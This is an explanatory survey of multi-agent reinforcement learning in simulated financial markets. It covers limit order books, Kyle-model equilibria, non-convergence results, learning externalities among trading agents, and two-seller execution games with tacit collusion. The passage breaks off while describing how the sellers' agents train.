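# Training many reinforcement-learning traders at once in a shared market: moving targets, doubtful equilibria and the problem of evaluation

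## Markets, learning traders and the yardsticks used to judge them

In finance, multi-agent reinforcement learning means training several trading programs in one simulated market. Each program, or agent, sends orders, makes a profit or a loss, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever earned more. Some researchers do this to find better trading strategies. Others want a market simulation whose participants do more than follow hand-written rules, or want to know what may happen when many firms run such programs on the same exchange.

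Each agent is part of the market that the others are learning about, so when one changes its behaviour, that market changes too. Training may then never settle, or it may settle on behaviour that some agent could still profit by changing. A good final profit may also mean little if the agent earned it against opponents that never adapt.

### The limit order book

More than half of the world's financial markets use a limit order book to match buyers with sellers, according to *Limit order books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010). The book is the list of unfilled buy and sell orders. In an example adapted from the survey, traders offer to buy two shares at $1.50, one at $1.49 and several more at $1.48, while the lowest offer to sell is at $1.53. The highest buying price ($1.50) is the bid, the lowest selling price ($1.53) is the ask, and the three-cent gap between them is the spread. The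 mid price, $1.515, is halfway between the bid and the ask.

Someone who wants to sell four shares immediately sends a market order. Two shares sell at $1.50, one at $1.49 and one at $1.48, an average of $1.4925. The best remaining buyer offers $1.48, so the mid price has dropped by a cent, to $1.505. This movement of the price against a trader, caused by the trader's own orders, is called price impact. A more patient seller could instead send a limit order offering the four shares at $1.52. The order would join the book and become the new ask. The seller would get $1.52 a share if buyers came, but they might not.

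The order with the best price in the book trades first, and among orders at the same price, the earliest trades first. Most exchanges use this rule, called price-time priority (*Latency and liquidity provision in a limit order book*, 2015). If a program cancels its order and sends a new one at the same price, the new order goes to the back of the queue.

### Three kinds of trader

A market maker quotes both a buying price and a selling price and hopes to earn the gap between them. In the book above, a market maker who buys at $1.50 and sells at $1.53 makes three cents a share. Gould and colleagues name two risks for the market maker. It may end up holding a large position it does not want, and some of its customers may know more about the asset than it does. If a customer knows the share is worth $1.40 and sells it at $1.50, the market maker loses ten cents.

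An execution agent has to buy or sell a given quantity by a deadline at the lowest possible cost. A typical example is a broker selling a large block of shares for a pension fund. Selling fast pushes the price down, as the four-share order did, while selling slowly exposes the broker to price changes in the meantime. The usual measure of success is implementation shortfall, the cost of the order relative to the price when it began. The impatient seller lost 2.25 cents a share against the initial mid price of $1.515, or nine cents in all.

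An informed trader knows something about the asset's value that the price does not yet reflect, and trades on it. A noise trader places random orders that carry no information about the value. Without noise traders, an informed trader could not hide its orders among random ones.

### The Kyle market

Order books are hard to analyse by hand, so much of the theory uses a simpler market from Kyle's *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985). In its one-round version, an informed trader learns the asset's value v and chooses an order x, which is negative for a sale. At the same time, noise traders send orders with a random total u. Market makers see only the total order flow, x + u, and fill every order at a single price p. Competition drives their expected profit to zero, so p equals their best estimate of v given the order flow. If v and u are normally distributed, the price changes by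 λ times the order flow. A large λ means that a small order moves the price a long way.

The informed trader earns (v − p)x. If v is measured from the price before trading, the expected profit is (v − λx)x, because the noise trades u average out to zero. A bigger order earns the margin on more units but shrinks the margin on all of them, so the expected profit peaks at x = v/(2λ). The market makers choose λ according to how much of the order flow they expect to be informed. When v and u both have a variance of 1, both conditions hold at λ = 1/2 and x = v. Kyle shows that the price then reflects half of the trader's private information.

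Suppose I informed traders all know v. Each trader's order moves the price for the others too, and if each chooses the most profitable order given the others' orders, each orders v/((I + 1)λ). *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) uses this market to test learning agents and states the solution. At unit variances, each trader orders v/√I, and λ = √I/(I + 1). The table shows the results for a few values of I.

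| Informed traders (I) | Order by each, per unit of v | λ | Share of v in the average price | Average profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.03 |

Adding informed traders makes prices more informative and lowers profit, even for the group as a whole: two traders together earn 0.47, less than the 0.50 that one would earn alone. With two traders and v = 1, neither can do better by changing only their own order. A trader who raises the order from 0.71 to 1.00 while the other's order stays the same pushes the expected price up to about 0.80 and earns about 0.20 instead of 0.24. Cutting the order to 0.50 lowers the profit to about 0.22. The two could earn more if both traded less, which would bring them to the joint optimum, the set of policies with the highest total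 payoff.

The Kyle market is attractive for experiments because its exact solution lets researchers compare what the agents learned with what theory prescribes. Such solutions are fairly rare. Choi and Larsen (2026), in *Existence and convergence of discrete-time Kyle models with multiple insiders*, credit Holden and Subrahmanyam (1992) with proving that an equilibrium exists when several traders trade over many rounds and all know the full value. The model in which each trader knows only part of the value dates from 1996, but Choi and Larsen proved that its equilibrium exists only in July 2026. A simulated order book with learning market makers and deadlines is much more complicated than either model, and no known formula gives its equilibrium.

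### How a trading program learns

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical score. The agent has a policy, a rule that turns what it observes (for example, the best prices, its holdings and the time left) into an action, such as an order. After each action it receives a reward, in trading usually some form of profit, and it adjusts the policy to collect more reward over time. Because the reward shows only how well the chosen action did, the agent has to explore by sometimes taking actions that do not look best at the moment. If it explores too little, it can settle into a habit without trying the alternatives.

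Choosing a reward for a learning trader is difficult. *A Financial Market Simulation Environment for Trading Agents Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mascioli, Gu and colleagues, 2024) presents PyMarketSim, an order-book simulator in which an agent's result is its cash at the end of a run plus the final value of its holdings. This result comes only once per run, which gives the agent very little to learn from, so the simulator can instead reward it for the change in its cash and holdings each time it returns to the market. These rewards add up to the final result. In some runs, *JaxMARL-HFT* (Mohl, Frey and colleagues, 2025) changes the goal itself by penalising a market-making agent for holding a large position. This agent is no longer maximising profit alone, so one should not expect its behaviour to match an equilibrium in which everyone does.

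Q-learning, the older of two common methods, keeps a table. For every situation s and every possible order x, the table holds an estimate of the total profit to come if the agent sends x now and acts as well as it can afterwards. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, define the value of a situation, V(s), as the expected profit now plus ρ times the expected value of the next situation, maximised over all orders x. The factor ρ, a little below 1, makes later profits count for less. The agent does not know these expectations, so it adjusts its estimates slightly after each trade. Suppose the entry for an order is 4.00, the order earns 0.30, the best entry for the next situation is 4.20 and ρ is 0.95. The agent calculates a target of 0.30 + 0.95 × 4.20 = 4.29. With a learning rate of 0.1, it moves the entry a tenth of the way there,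 to about 4.03. The agent usually sends the order with the highest entry but occasionally sends a random one. In Tran and Yu's experiments, as is common, the chance of a random order shrinks as training goes on.

A table becomes impractical once the agent has to read a whole order book. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017, instead uses a neural network that outputs a probability for each action. The agent trades for a while with its current policy, and a value baseline predicts how much profit each situation should bring. Training raises the probability of an action that did better than the baseline and lowers it for one that did worse. PPO limits each update because data collected under the old policy are a poor guide to a very different one. With the common setting of 0.2, if an action with a probability of 0.10 did better than the baseline,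 the update gains nothing from raising its probability above 0.12. This does not limit how fast the other agents in the market change.

### Several learners, one market

The standard mathematical model of such a market is the stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang, 2021) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions for each player, each player's payoff for every combination of state and actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and a discount factor like ρ above. In an order-book market, the state would include the book and every agent's holdings. The next state depends on all the agents' orders, so no single agent controls it.

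The simplest way to train in such a game is independent learning, in which all agents update during the same period and each treats the others as part of its environment. *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines this precisely for methods that adjust a policy step by step, with each player calculating its adjustment using only data from its own play. Mohl and colleagues train this way, with a separate PPO network for each type of agent, so an agent learns about its rivals only through what it observes in the market. The alternative is to update one agent at a time while the others' policies stay frozen. The agent in training then faces a stationary environment, one whose rules stay the same, which is the situation Q-learning and PPO were designed for. Ozdaglar and colleagues point out that classical reinforcement learning assumes such an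 environment, with no adaptive agents in it.

Once training has ended and every policy is frozen, an agent's best response is the policy that would earn it the most, given what the others do. When every policy is a best response to the rest, the set of policies is a Nash equilibrium, as with the orders in the table above. An agent's regret is what it could gain by switching to its best response while the others stay as they are. With v = 1, a Kyle trader who orders 1.00 against a rival's 0.71 could raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.24 by switching, so its regret is about 0.04. In a Nash equilibrium, every agent's regret is zero. Learning rarely reaches an equilibrium exactly, so researchers also use the ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could gain more than a small amount ε by switching.

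Outside the Kyle market, the best response usually has no formula, so researchers such as Mascioli and colleagues train a new trader against the frozen policies and take its extra profit as an estimate of regret. The new trader may fail to find the best response, so the estimate can easily be too low. A small estimate therefore doesn't show that the policies are close to equilibrium.

Playing the equilibrium also doesn't guarantee a good result against the actual opponents. Ozdaglar and colleagues describe a classroom game in which everyone picks a number between 0 and 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. The only equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0. In experiments the average is around 30, so the winning number is near 20 and the students who reasoned their way to 0 lose. If the class plays repeatedly and sees the results, the picks drift towards 0.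 A policy's score thus depends on which other policies it faces and how long they have been learning.

### Fixed opponents, and what to ask of a result

Because equilibria are hard to compute, many experiments compare learning agents with heuristic traders, which follow fixed hand-written rules. Zero-intelligence traders, which Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder introduced in 1993, demand a random profit and post an order at the corresponding price. A time-weighted average price (TWAP) schedule trades the same quantity in every period, so an order for 1,000 shares over ten periods becomes 100 shares in each. The Avellaneda-Stoikov rule, from 2008, uses a formula to set a market maker's buy and sell quotes, and lowers both when the market maker holds too much of the asset. Mohl and colleagues use TWAP as a baseline for their execution agent and the Avellaneda-Stoikov rule as a baseline for their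 market maker.

These rules take little compute and make experiments easier to compare, but they never respond to other traders. A market maker that trains against a TWAP seller can learn to expect the next 100 shares, and some of its profit may come from that regularity alone.

A flat profit curve is weaker evidence of convergence than it seems, because an agent's profit can hold steady while its policy and its rivals' policies keep changing. The evidence is stronger if the policies themselves also stop changing, and if this happens again when training restarts from a different random seed.

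Cheridito, Dupret and Wu (2025) acknowledge in *ABIDES-MARL* that multi-agent reinforcement learning has no general guarantee of reaching a Nash equilibrium. They treat a stable outcome in their simulator as resembling an equilibrium, without claiming that it is one. In a Kyle market, researchers can check the outcome against the equilibrium formula. Elsewhere, they can either estimate regret or leave open whether the outcome is an equilibrium.

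A result also depends on what the researchers measured it against. They may have used the agent's training partners, a fixed rule such as TWAP, or a new agent trained only to exploit the finished policy. An execution agent can beat TWAP comfortably and still lose heavily to a market maker that has had time to adapt to it.

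## Why traders that learn at the same time disturb one another

A trader that learns alongside others in the same market faces two disturbances. The other traders change their policies, so the order that earned most yesterday may not earn most today. They also explore, and their random orders move the prices everyone else is learning from. The changes in policy can keep the traders cycling through the same strategies even if each one calculates its best response perfectly. Exploration distorts the data, so a trader that could find its best response from clean data may draw the wrong conclusion.

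### When everyone responds at once

The Kyle market shows the effect of changing policies with no noise or learning errors in the way. Suppose I informed traders all know v, and trader i orders b_i times v. Hold λ at its equilibrium value of √I/(I + 1), and let B stand for the sum of the other traders' b. Trader i's expected profit is v² × b_i × (1 − λ(b_i + B)), which peaks at

b_i = 1/(2λ) − B/2.

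For every unit that the others add, the best response is to order half a unit less.

The traders now meet repeatedly, and in each round every trader simultaneously switches to its best response to what the others did in the round before. The table, calculated from the formula rather than measured in an experiment, gives the order per unit of v when all the traders start from the same order.

| Round | Two traders | Three traders | Four traders |
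|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.45 | −0.26 |
| Equilibrium | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

Two traders converge, three cycle for ever and four move further from equilibrium each round. If each of I traders orders d too much, each then responds to a surplus of (I − 1)d from the others by ordering (I − 1)d/2 less than its equilibrium amount. A shared error is therefore multiplied by −(I − 1)/2 in each round, which is −1/2 for two traders, −1 for three and −3/2 for four. By round 2 the four traders together push the expected price to 1.16v, so each loses money even though it knows the asset's value exactly. By round 5 they are selling the asset even though they know it is worth more than its price.

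The three traders' orders average 0.58 over the cycle, exactly the equilibrium order, although no trader ever sends an order of that size. The cycle still lowers their profits. With v = 1, each trader earns 0.06 in one round and 0.19 in the next, an average of 0.125, compared with 0.144 in equilibrium.

Smaller steps help the orders settle. If each trader moves only a fraction h of the way towards its best response, each update multiplies a shared error by 1 − h(I + 1)/2, and the orders settle as long as h is below 4/(I + 1). Four traders need h below 0.8, and ten need it below 0.36. With h = 0.5, the four traders' orders go from 0.60 to 0.475, then 0.506, then 0.498. The largest safe step shrinks as more learners enter the market, but PPO's limit on each update does not depend on how many there are.

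Having the traders take turns also works. If the four traders start at 0.60 and respond one after another, each to the others' latest orders, then after each has had two turns, their orders lie between 0.46 and 0.54. The table uses the same best-response rule, so the trouble there comes from all the traders applying it at once. Another common remedy is for many traders to share one policy, so that fewer policies change at the same time.

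All this assumes that λ stays fixed. If the market makers reset it in every round to fit the traders' latest orders, the traders' next order becomes b/2 + 1/(2Ib), and the shared error shrinks to zero for any number of traders. Four traders starting at 0.60 reach 0.508 after one round and 0.500 after two. When informed traders trade more heavily, the same news produces a larger order flow, so the market makers change the price less per unit of flow. The lower λ makes larger orders worthwhile, which offsets the traders' incentive to cut back. Whether simultaneous learning settles can therefore depend on how quickly the rest of the market adjusts, as well as on the learners.

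Economists know the version with a fixed λ from Cournot's 1838 model, in which several sellers of the same good each choose a quantity and the price falls in proportion to the total. A seller's profit has the same form as the Kyle trader's, so its best response also falls by half a unit for each unit the others add. Matsumoto and Szidarovszky (2014), in *Theocharis Problem Reconsidered in Differentiated Oligopoly*, credit Theocharis (1960) with showing that the equilibrium is stable with two sellers, borderline with three and unstable with more. They credit Fisher (1961) with showing that small enough adjustment steps restore stability, as they do for the traders.

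Puu (2006), in *Rational Expectations and the Cournot-Theocharis Problem*, traces the result further back, to a 1939 article by Palander, and works out how the swings develop. Output cannot fall below zero, so the swings eventually stop growing. If four or more sellers stay in the market, they end up in a two-round cycle in which all of them shut down every second round. If they all learn this pattern and respond to what happened two rounds ago, the cycle becomes four rounds long, and learning that pattern makes it eight. Puu proves that the only repeating pattern the sellers can all learn without destroying it is the equilibrium itself, which is unstable.

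### What no learning rule can guarantee

The Kyle traders could avoid this problem by taking smaller steps. Game theorists have asked whether any adjustment rule works in every game. Their answers are mostly negative, though each depends on particular conditions.

*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) calls a learning rule uncoupled if a player's adjustment can depend on what everyone is doing and on the player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. Independent learning fits this description, since each trading agent learns from its own profit alone. The paper proves that if a family of games includes all the small variations on a certain game, and each game in the family has a single Nash equilibrium, then no uncoupled rule that adjusts play deterministically and smoothly in continuous time converges to equilibrium in every game of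 the family.

One of Hart and Mas-Colell's proofs uses a three-player game that James Jordan introduced in 1993. Each player chooses between two actions and wants to differ from the next player in a ring, so the only equilibrium is for all three to choose at random with even odds. A small change to the third player's payoffs produces a game whose only equilibrium has player 1 choosing the first action, say, 52% of the time while the other two stay at 50%. A rule that converges must leave player 1 at rest there. But player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule must also leave player 1 at rest at 52% in the original game, where the equilibrium is 50%. The same argument applies to each player, so none of them directly corrects their own error, and Hart and Mas-Colell show that small errors must then grow in some direction.

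The theorem still allows rules that work in special kinds of game. Hart and Mas-Colell list uncoupled rules that reach equilibrium in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, and others that reach correlated equilibrium, a looser concept in which the players' choices may depend on a shared signal. The Kyle traders who move part of the way are another special case, because their payoffs always have the same simple shape. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, also studied random uncoupled rules in repeated games and found one that converges to approximate equilibria.

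Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, drop the restriction on what players know and allow any continuous, deterministic rule that stays at a Nash equilibrium once it is there. Under their strict definition, a rule converges only if some continuous quantity falls at every moment while play is out of equilibrium and has the same value at all equilibria that connect to one another. They give a two-player game with three actions each in which no rule converges in this sense. The equilibria of this game form a closed loop, while the space of all possible strategies has no hole. Roughly speaking, a rule that moved every point steadily onto the loop would have to tear the space, just as a whole disc cannot be slid onto its rim without breaking.

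This game depends on exact ties between payoffs, and almost any small random change to the payoffs removes them. For games without such ties, Milionis and colleagues give a rule that always converges, which is to pick one equilibrium and move straight towards it. But the players would have to calculate the equilibrium before they started, which defeats the purpose of learning. Aiming for an approximate equilibrium does not remove the difficulty either. An earlier version of the work, *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022), shows that for payoffs between 0 and 1 the impossibility extends to ε-Nash equilibria with ε up to about 0.09. This result covers a whole range of games rather than one exceptional case, but it requires the rule to stand still at every approximate equilibrium, which is a stronger demand.

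The question is still open for ordinary games. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, describe two families of rules that converge in all games without ties, and show that computing even a single step of either is intractable under standard assumptions in complexity theory. They conjecture that the same is true of every rule that always converges, and explain why the usual proof methods are unlikely to settle the matter.

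These theorems help explain why independent PPO has no general guarantee of reaching equilibrium, but none of them shows that a particular group of trading agents will fail. PPO agents choose actions at random and update in discrete steps, so the deterministic results do not apply to them directly.

*The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Farmer and Galla, 2018) examines how often learning fails in typical games by drawing payoffs at random. Players learn by keeping a score for each action. The score fades at a rate α, and β determines how strongly a player favours high-scoring actions. Players calculate what every action would have earned, so they don't need to explore, and any instability comes only from their changing policies. When payoffs are uncorrelated across players and each player has many actions, learning settles only if α/β is above √((p − 1)e),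 where p is the number of players and e is about 2.72. That threshold is 1.6 for two players and 4.9 for ten. Below it, players with conflicting interests mostly fall into chaos, meaning irregular behaviour that never repeats. In one run with three players and 20 actions, the probability of choosing a given action varied by a factor of up to 10^20.

Players with short memories and only a mild preference for actions that have succeeded are therefore more likely to settle, and the requirement gets stricter as more players join. The same is true of the fraction h in the Kyle market. Random payoffs are not much like those of a real market, though, where a trader's profit usually changes smoothly with order size. The thresholds therefore suggest that large groups of learners may fail to settle, but they should not be used as a forecast for any exchange.

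Chaos can also occur when interests are largely aligned. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2025) studies a very large population choosing repeatedly between two options, such as two roads, where delay rises in proportion to the number of users. Individuals learn at different, fixed speeds. When delay rises faster on one option than on the other, fast enough learning provably leads to chaos. The share of the population using each option still matches the equilibrium on average over time, as the average order of the three cycling Kyle traders did, but the average delay is higher than in equilibrium. For example, if two roads are identical and the share of drivers on one alternates between 70% and 30%, that share averages 50%, but total delay is 16% higher than with an even split. An average that matches the equilibrium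 is therefore poor evidence that the agents are playing it.

### What exploration does to the others' data

The Kyle market also shows how one trader's exploration slows another's learning. With two traders and v = 1, the equilibrium order is 0.71, and at that order the noise trades alone give a trader's profit a standard deviation of about 0.33. Ordering 1.00 instead lowers average profit by only about 0.04, so a trader needs many rounds to detect the mistake. If its rival also explores by sending random orders with the same variance as the noise trades, the variance of the trader's profit doubles, and so does the number of rounds it needs.

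More data would fix that, but exploration can also lead traders to learn the wrong strategy. Suppose the rival's orders during training are random and independent of v. On average the rival then adds nothing to the order flow, and the best response is 1/(2λ) = 1.06 instead of 0.71. If both traders train like this, both learn 1.06. When they stop exploring and use what they learned, they push the expected price all the way to v and earn nothing, against 0.24 each in equilibrium. Each trader correctly learned what was profitable during training, but its rival was behaving differently then.

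### Ten stocks with learning investors

In *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025) measured this kind of damage in a simulated stock market. They call it a learning externality, meaning the harm that one agent's learning does to the others.

Gufler and colleagues' market contains ten US stocks, including IBM, Coca-Cola and American Express, which they chose to be as different from one another as possible. One representative investor stands in for the rest of the market. Its demand for a stock depends on the price, five characteristics such as profitability and book value, and "latent demand", which covers sentiment and everything else. They estimated the investor's demand from the reported holdings of US institutions between 1982 and 2021, using a method from the economists Koijen and Yogo. At the estimated sensitivity, buying 1% of a stock's shares raises its price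 by about 2.7%. The characteristics and latent demand tend to drift back towards their averages, so the price of a stock with unusually high latent demand tends to fall. Traders can profit from this pattern if they learn to recognise it.

One, two or five learning traders then enter the market for a single stock, with combined wealth equal to 1%, 5% or 10% of the stock's market value. In each period, every trader splits its wealth between the stock and a riskless asset, without borrowing or short selling, and sells all its stock one period later. The traders learn by deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a method from 2015 that trains two neural networks. The critic estimates how much reward an action will bring in a given situation, and the actor chooses the action and is adjusted toward choices with higher estimates. This method suits traders whose action is a continuous quantity,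 here the share of wealth to invest. For each combination of stock, number of traders and wealth, Gufler and colleagues ran 50 simulations of 48,500 training periods, then tested the trained policies on new price histories.

The benchmark for the learners is a group of rational traders who have the same information and wealth but also know how prices form. These traders can therefore work out latent demand from the price and anticipate their own price impact. Their game has a single equilibrium, in which the share they invest depends only on z, a weighted sum of the public signals that predicts the return.

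By design, the learners do not observe past trades. They see only the stock's characteristics and a price calculated before any of them trades, neither of which depends on earlier orders. In the standard account of collusion, traders hold back because their rivals would punish them for competing harder. These learners cannot punish one another because they have no record of what the others did, so Gufler and colleagues can attribute the difference from the benchmark to faulty learning. Groups of these learners also traded too much, whereas colluding traders would trade too little, which supports that explanation.

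The learners correctly invested more when z was higher and less when their own wealth, and so their price impact, was larger, but they didn't cut back enough. Between a market with a single trader holding 1% of the market value and one with five traders holding a combined 10%, the share invested fell by 29 percentage points for rational traders but by only 7 for learners. The learners also reacted to irrelevant details. When Gufler and colleagues changed the signals in ways that left z the same, the share a learner invested varied with a standard deviation of 24 to 41 percentage points, depending on the setting.

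The next table compares average returns per period, first for the benchmark and then for the learners. The learners' returns are calculated from the benchmark returns and the shortfalls that Gufler and colleagues report.

| Traders | Combined wealth 1% | Combined wealth 5% | Combined wealth 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6% / 3.7% | 2.9% / 1.3% | 2.2% / 0.0% |
| 2 | 4.5% / 3.4% | 2.4% / 1.6% | 1.8% / 0.9% |
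| 5 | 4.4% / 3.3% | 1.9% / 0.1% | 1.2% / −1.8% |

Five learning traders with a combined 10% of the market value lose money on average, though they could have earned a small positive return by leaving everything in the riskless asset. The shortfall against the benchmark grows from about 1 percentage point for five small traders to 3 points for five large ones. It changes less regularly with the number of traders. With the same combined 10% of the market value, one trader falls 2.2 points short, two fall 0.9 points short and five fall 3.0 points short. Since a trader learning alone also falls short, part of the shortfall must come from something other than rivals.

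Gufler and colleagues give one such reason. A small error in the share invested lowers a large trader's expected return more than a small trader's, because the large trader's own price impact makes that return fall faster as the share moves away from the best one in either direction.

A controlled comparison isolated the effect of other learners. One learner trained alongside rational traders who played their equilibrium strategy, and another trained in the usual way, alongside learners who were exploring. Both were then tested against the same opponents, learners that had finished training and no longer explored, so any difference in returns must come from training. With five traders, the learner with rational training partners earned about 0.3% more when combined wealth was 1%, 1.5% more at 5% and 2.8% more at 10%. With two traders the gain was between 0.2% and 0.3%, and for the smallest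 traders it was well within the variation between stocks.

However, this comparison changes more than exploration. Rational partners also respond correctly to the signals, so a learner that trains with them has a better-behaved market to learn in. A finer breakdown keeps the learner's opponents the same and changes only whether they explore during training. The next table splits the gap to the benchmark into three parts, in percentage points.

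| Traders, combined wealth | Total gap | Because rivals play worse than in the benchmark | Because the learner misses its best response to finished rivals | Because rivals explore during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1% | 1.02 | −0.72 | 1.66 | 0.08 |
| 5, 1% | 1.07 | −0.63 | 1.87 | −0.18 |
| 2, 5% | 0.74 | −1.57 | 2.09 | 0.22 |
| 5, 5% | 1.77 | −1.39 | 2.53 | 0.62 |
| 2, 10% | 0.91 | −1.28 | 1.83 | 0.36 |
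| 5, 10% | 3.02 | −0.88 | 2.91 | 0.99 |

The column for weaker rivals is negative because these learners leave more predictable returns unexploited than rational opponents would, so a perfectly informed trader would earn more against them. Exploration by rivals reduces returns in every case but one, and the harm grows with the traders' wealth, but it accounts for at most about a third of the gap. The larger part comes from the learner's failure to find the best response to opponents whose policies are frozen and who do not explore.

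The discount factor may explain some of that failure. A trader's choice affects its return over only one period, but the critic estimates the sum of all future returns, discounted at 0.99 per period. It therefore has to detect differences of a few hundredths in a total of around 100. Gufler and colleagues do not report runs with a discount factor of zero, which would remove this difficulty.

A second feature of the training limits what the experiment can show about changing policies. During training, the traders' shares are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, so a rival behaves the same way whether or not it has learned anything. On this description, the traders' environment does not change as their rivals' policies improve, and the cycles in the Kyle example could not arise. The experiment is informative about exploration, including the mismatch between training and trading, but it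 provides little evidence about traders that keep responding to one another's latest policies.

Without any traders, public signals leave 86.7% of the variance of a stock's returns unexplained, and a higher share means a more efficient market. Five learners with a combined 10% raised that figure by 6.5%, against 10.1% for rational traders. When the supply of shares temporarily increased, rational traders absorbed about 15% of the resulting price fall, while the five learners made the fall slightly worse than it would have been with no traders. Gufler and colleagues explain that the learners treat the lower price as a sign of weak latent demand, which recovers only slowly. The rational traders know that the extra supply will disappear in the next period. This comparison is less fair than the one on efficiency, because the rational traders get information that the learners never had a chance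 to learn.

Real firms may do less of their experimenting in live markets. Gufler and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that firms regularly retrain their models on price data that already reflect other firms' programs. They recommend that regulators first test a trading program alone, in a simulated market whose prices respond to its orders, and then alongside other learning programs. Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had called in 2024 for extensive training and testing in simulations with many agents.

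The one-period design leaves out much of what traders do. A trader that must sell everything after one period cannot spread a large order over time, build up a position, or learn how today's order will affect tomorrow's price. Each trader also deals in only one stock, so it never chooses between investments. The representative investor's sensitivity to prices is fixed, so other market participants cannot adapt to the learners the way the Kyle market makers did when they reset λ.

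## Two sellers who learn together and miss the Nash equilibrium

A trader with a large position usually sells it in pieces, but the one-period traders of Gufler and colleagues could not do this. In *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium and emergence of tacit collusion* (2024, revised February 2026), Lillo and Macrì trained two agents that each sell 100 shares of the same asset over ten periods. Each agent's sales lower the price the other receives. The agents did not reach the game's known Nash equilibrium. On average they sold more slowly than equilibrium sellers would, and in many runs both had lower trading costs than at equilibrium.

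### Permanent and temporary impact

The market follows a model that Robert Almgren and Neil Chriss published around 2000, which splits price impact into two parts. Temporary impact lowers the price only for the trade that causes it, as when a large market order uses up the highest offers to buy and new buyers then refill the book. Permanent impact lowers the price for every later trade, whoever makes it.

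In Lillo and Macrì's version, a seller who sells v shares in a period receives the latest mid price minus αv for each share. The mid price then falls by κ times the total number of shares the two sellers sold, and a random shock moves it up or down. The experiments start at a price of $10 with α = 0.002 and κ = 0.001, so selling ten shares costs the seller two cents a share in temporary impact and lowers the mid price by one cent for both sellers from then on.

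A lone seller who cares only about expected cost should use TWAP. Doubling the size of a trade quadruples its temporary cost, so an uneven schedule costs more. A second seller changes the best schedule. Schied and Zhang (2013), in *A state-constrained differential game arising in optimal portfolio liquidation*, explain that one seller's permanent impact looks to the other like a downward trend in the price. A seller who expects the price to fall wants to sell early, and when both do so, their early trades are large and expensive.

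Schied and Zhang proved that for any number of sellers there is exactly one Nash equilibrium among schedules fixed in advance. Those schedules remain an equilibrium when sellers may adjust to random price movements, but the proof leaves open whether other equilibria exist in that case. Under their formula, two identical sellers who ignore risk each sell a constant fraction of what they sold in the previous period. With Lillo and Macrì's parameters, each sells about 19 shares in the first period and 4 in the last, while TWAP would sell 10 in every period.

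### An example with two periods

A smaller version of the game, worked out by hand here, shows why the equilibrium is worse for both sellers than selling evenly. Each seller has one unit to sell over two periods, temporary impact is 1, permanent impact is 0.5 and there are no random shocks. If a seller sells x in the first period and the rival sells y, the seller's cost is

x² + (1 − x)² + 0.5(1 − x)(x + y).

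The two squares are the temporary costs of the two trades. The last term is the permanent impact of both sellers' first trades on the units the seller still holds. The cost is lowest at x = 0.5 + y/6, so the best response is to sell a little faster when the rival sells faster.

| Outcome | A sells first | B sells first | A's cost | B's cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint optimum | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 1.500 |
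| A alone deviates | 0.583 | 0.500 | 0.740 | 0.771 | 1.510 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.760 | 0.760 | 1.520 |
| One fast, one slow | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.720 | 0.820 | 1.540 |

At the joint optimum, both sell evenly and each pays 0.75. Seller A can lower its own cost to 0.740 by selling 0.583 first, because it then sells more before B's first trade lowers the price. This raises B's cost to 0.771, an increase about twice the 0.010 that A saves. B has the same incentive, and in equilibrium both sell 0.6 first and each pays 0.76.

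Two sellers who calculate their best responses perfectly would reach the equilibrium quickly. If both start at 0.5 and repeatedly respond to each other's last schedule, they move to 0.583, then 0.597, then 0.600. Each round divides their shared error by six, even though both respond at once. The cycles seen with three Kyle traders cannot occur in this example, so if learning agents stay away from the equilibrium in a game like this, the reason is probably how they learn.

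Finding the equilibrium changes the sellers' costs little, though. In the example, the Nash cost is 1.3% above the joint optimum. In Lillo and Macrì's ten-period market, ignoring who trades first within a period, two TWAP sellers would each pay $11.00 on a position worth $1,000, and two sellers following the Nash schedule would each pay about $11.22.

### How the agents train

The agents use double deep Q-learning, which replaces the table of ordinary Q-learning with neural networks. Each agent uses its main network to estimate the total future reward from each possible trade and pick the best one. It uses an older copy of that network to calculate the targets for learning. Using one network to pick a trade and another to evaluate it makes the agent less likely to overrate trades that looked good by luck.

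An agent observes the period, its own remaining shares and the latest mid price. It does not observe the other seller's holdings or trades, and learns about them only through the price. Its action is the number of shares to sell, and its reward is the money it receives for them. It has to sell everything by the tenth period. Lillo and Macrì let the agents trade one after the other within each period and toss a coin to decide who goes first, because the first seller's impact further lowers the price the second one receives.

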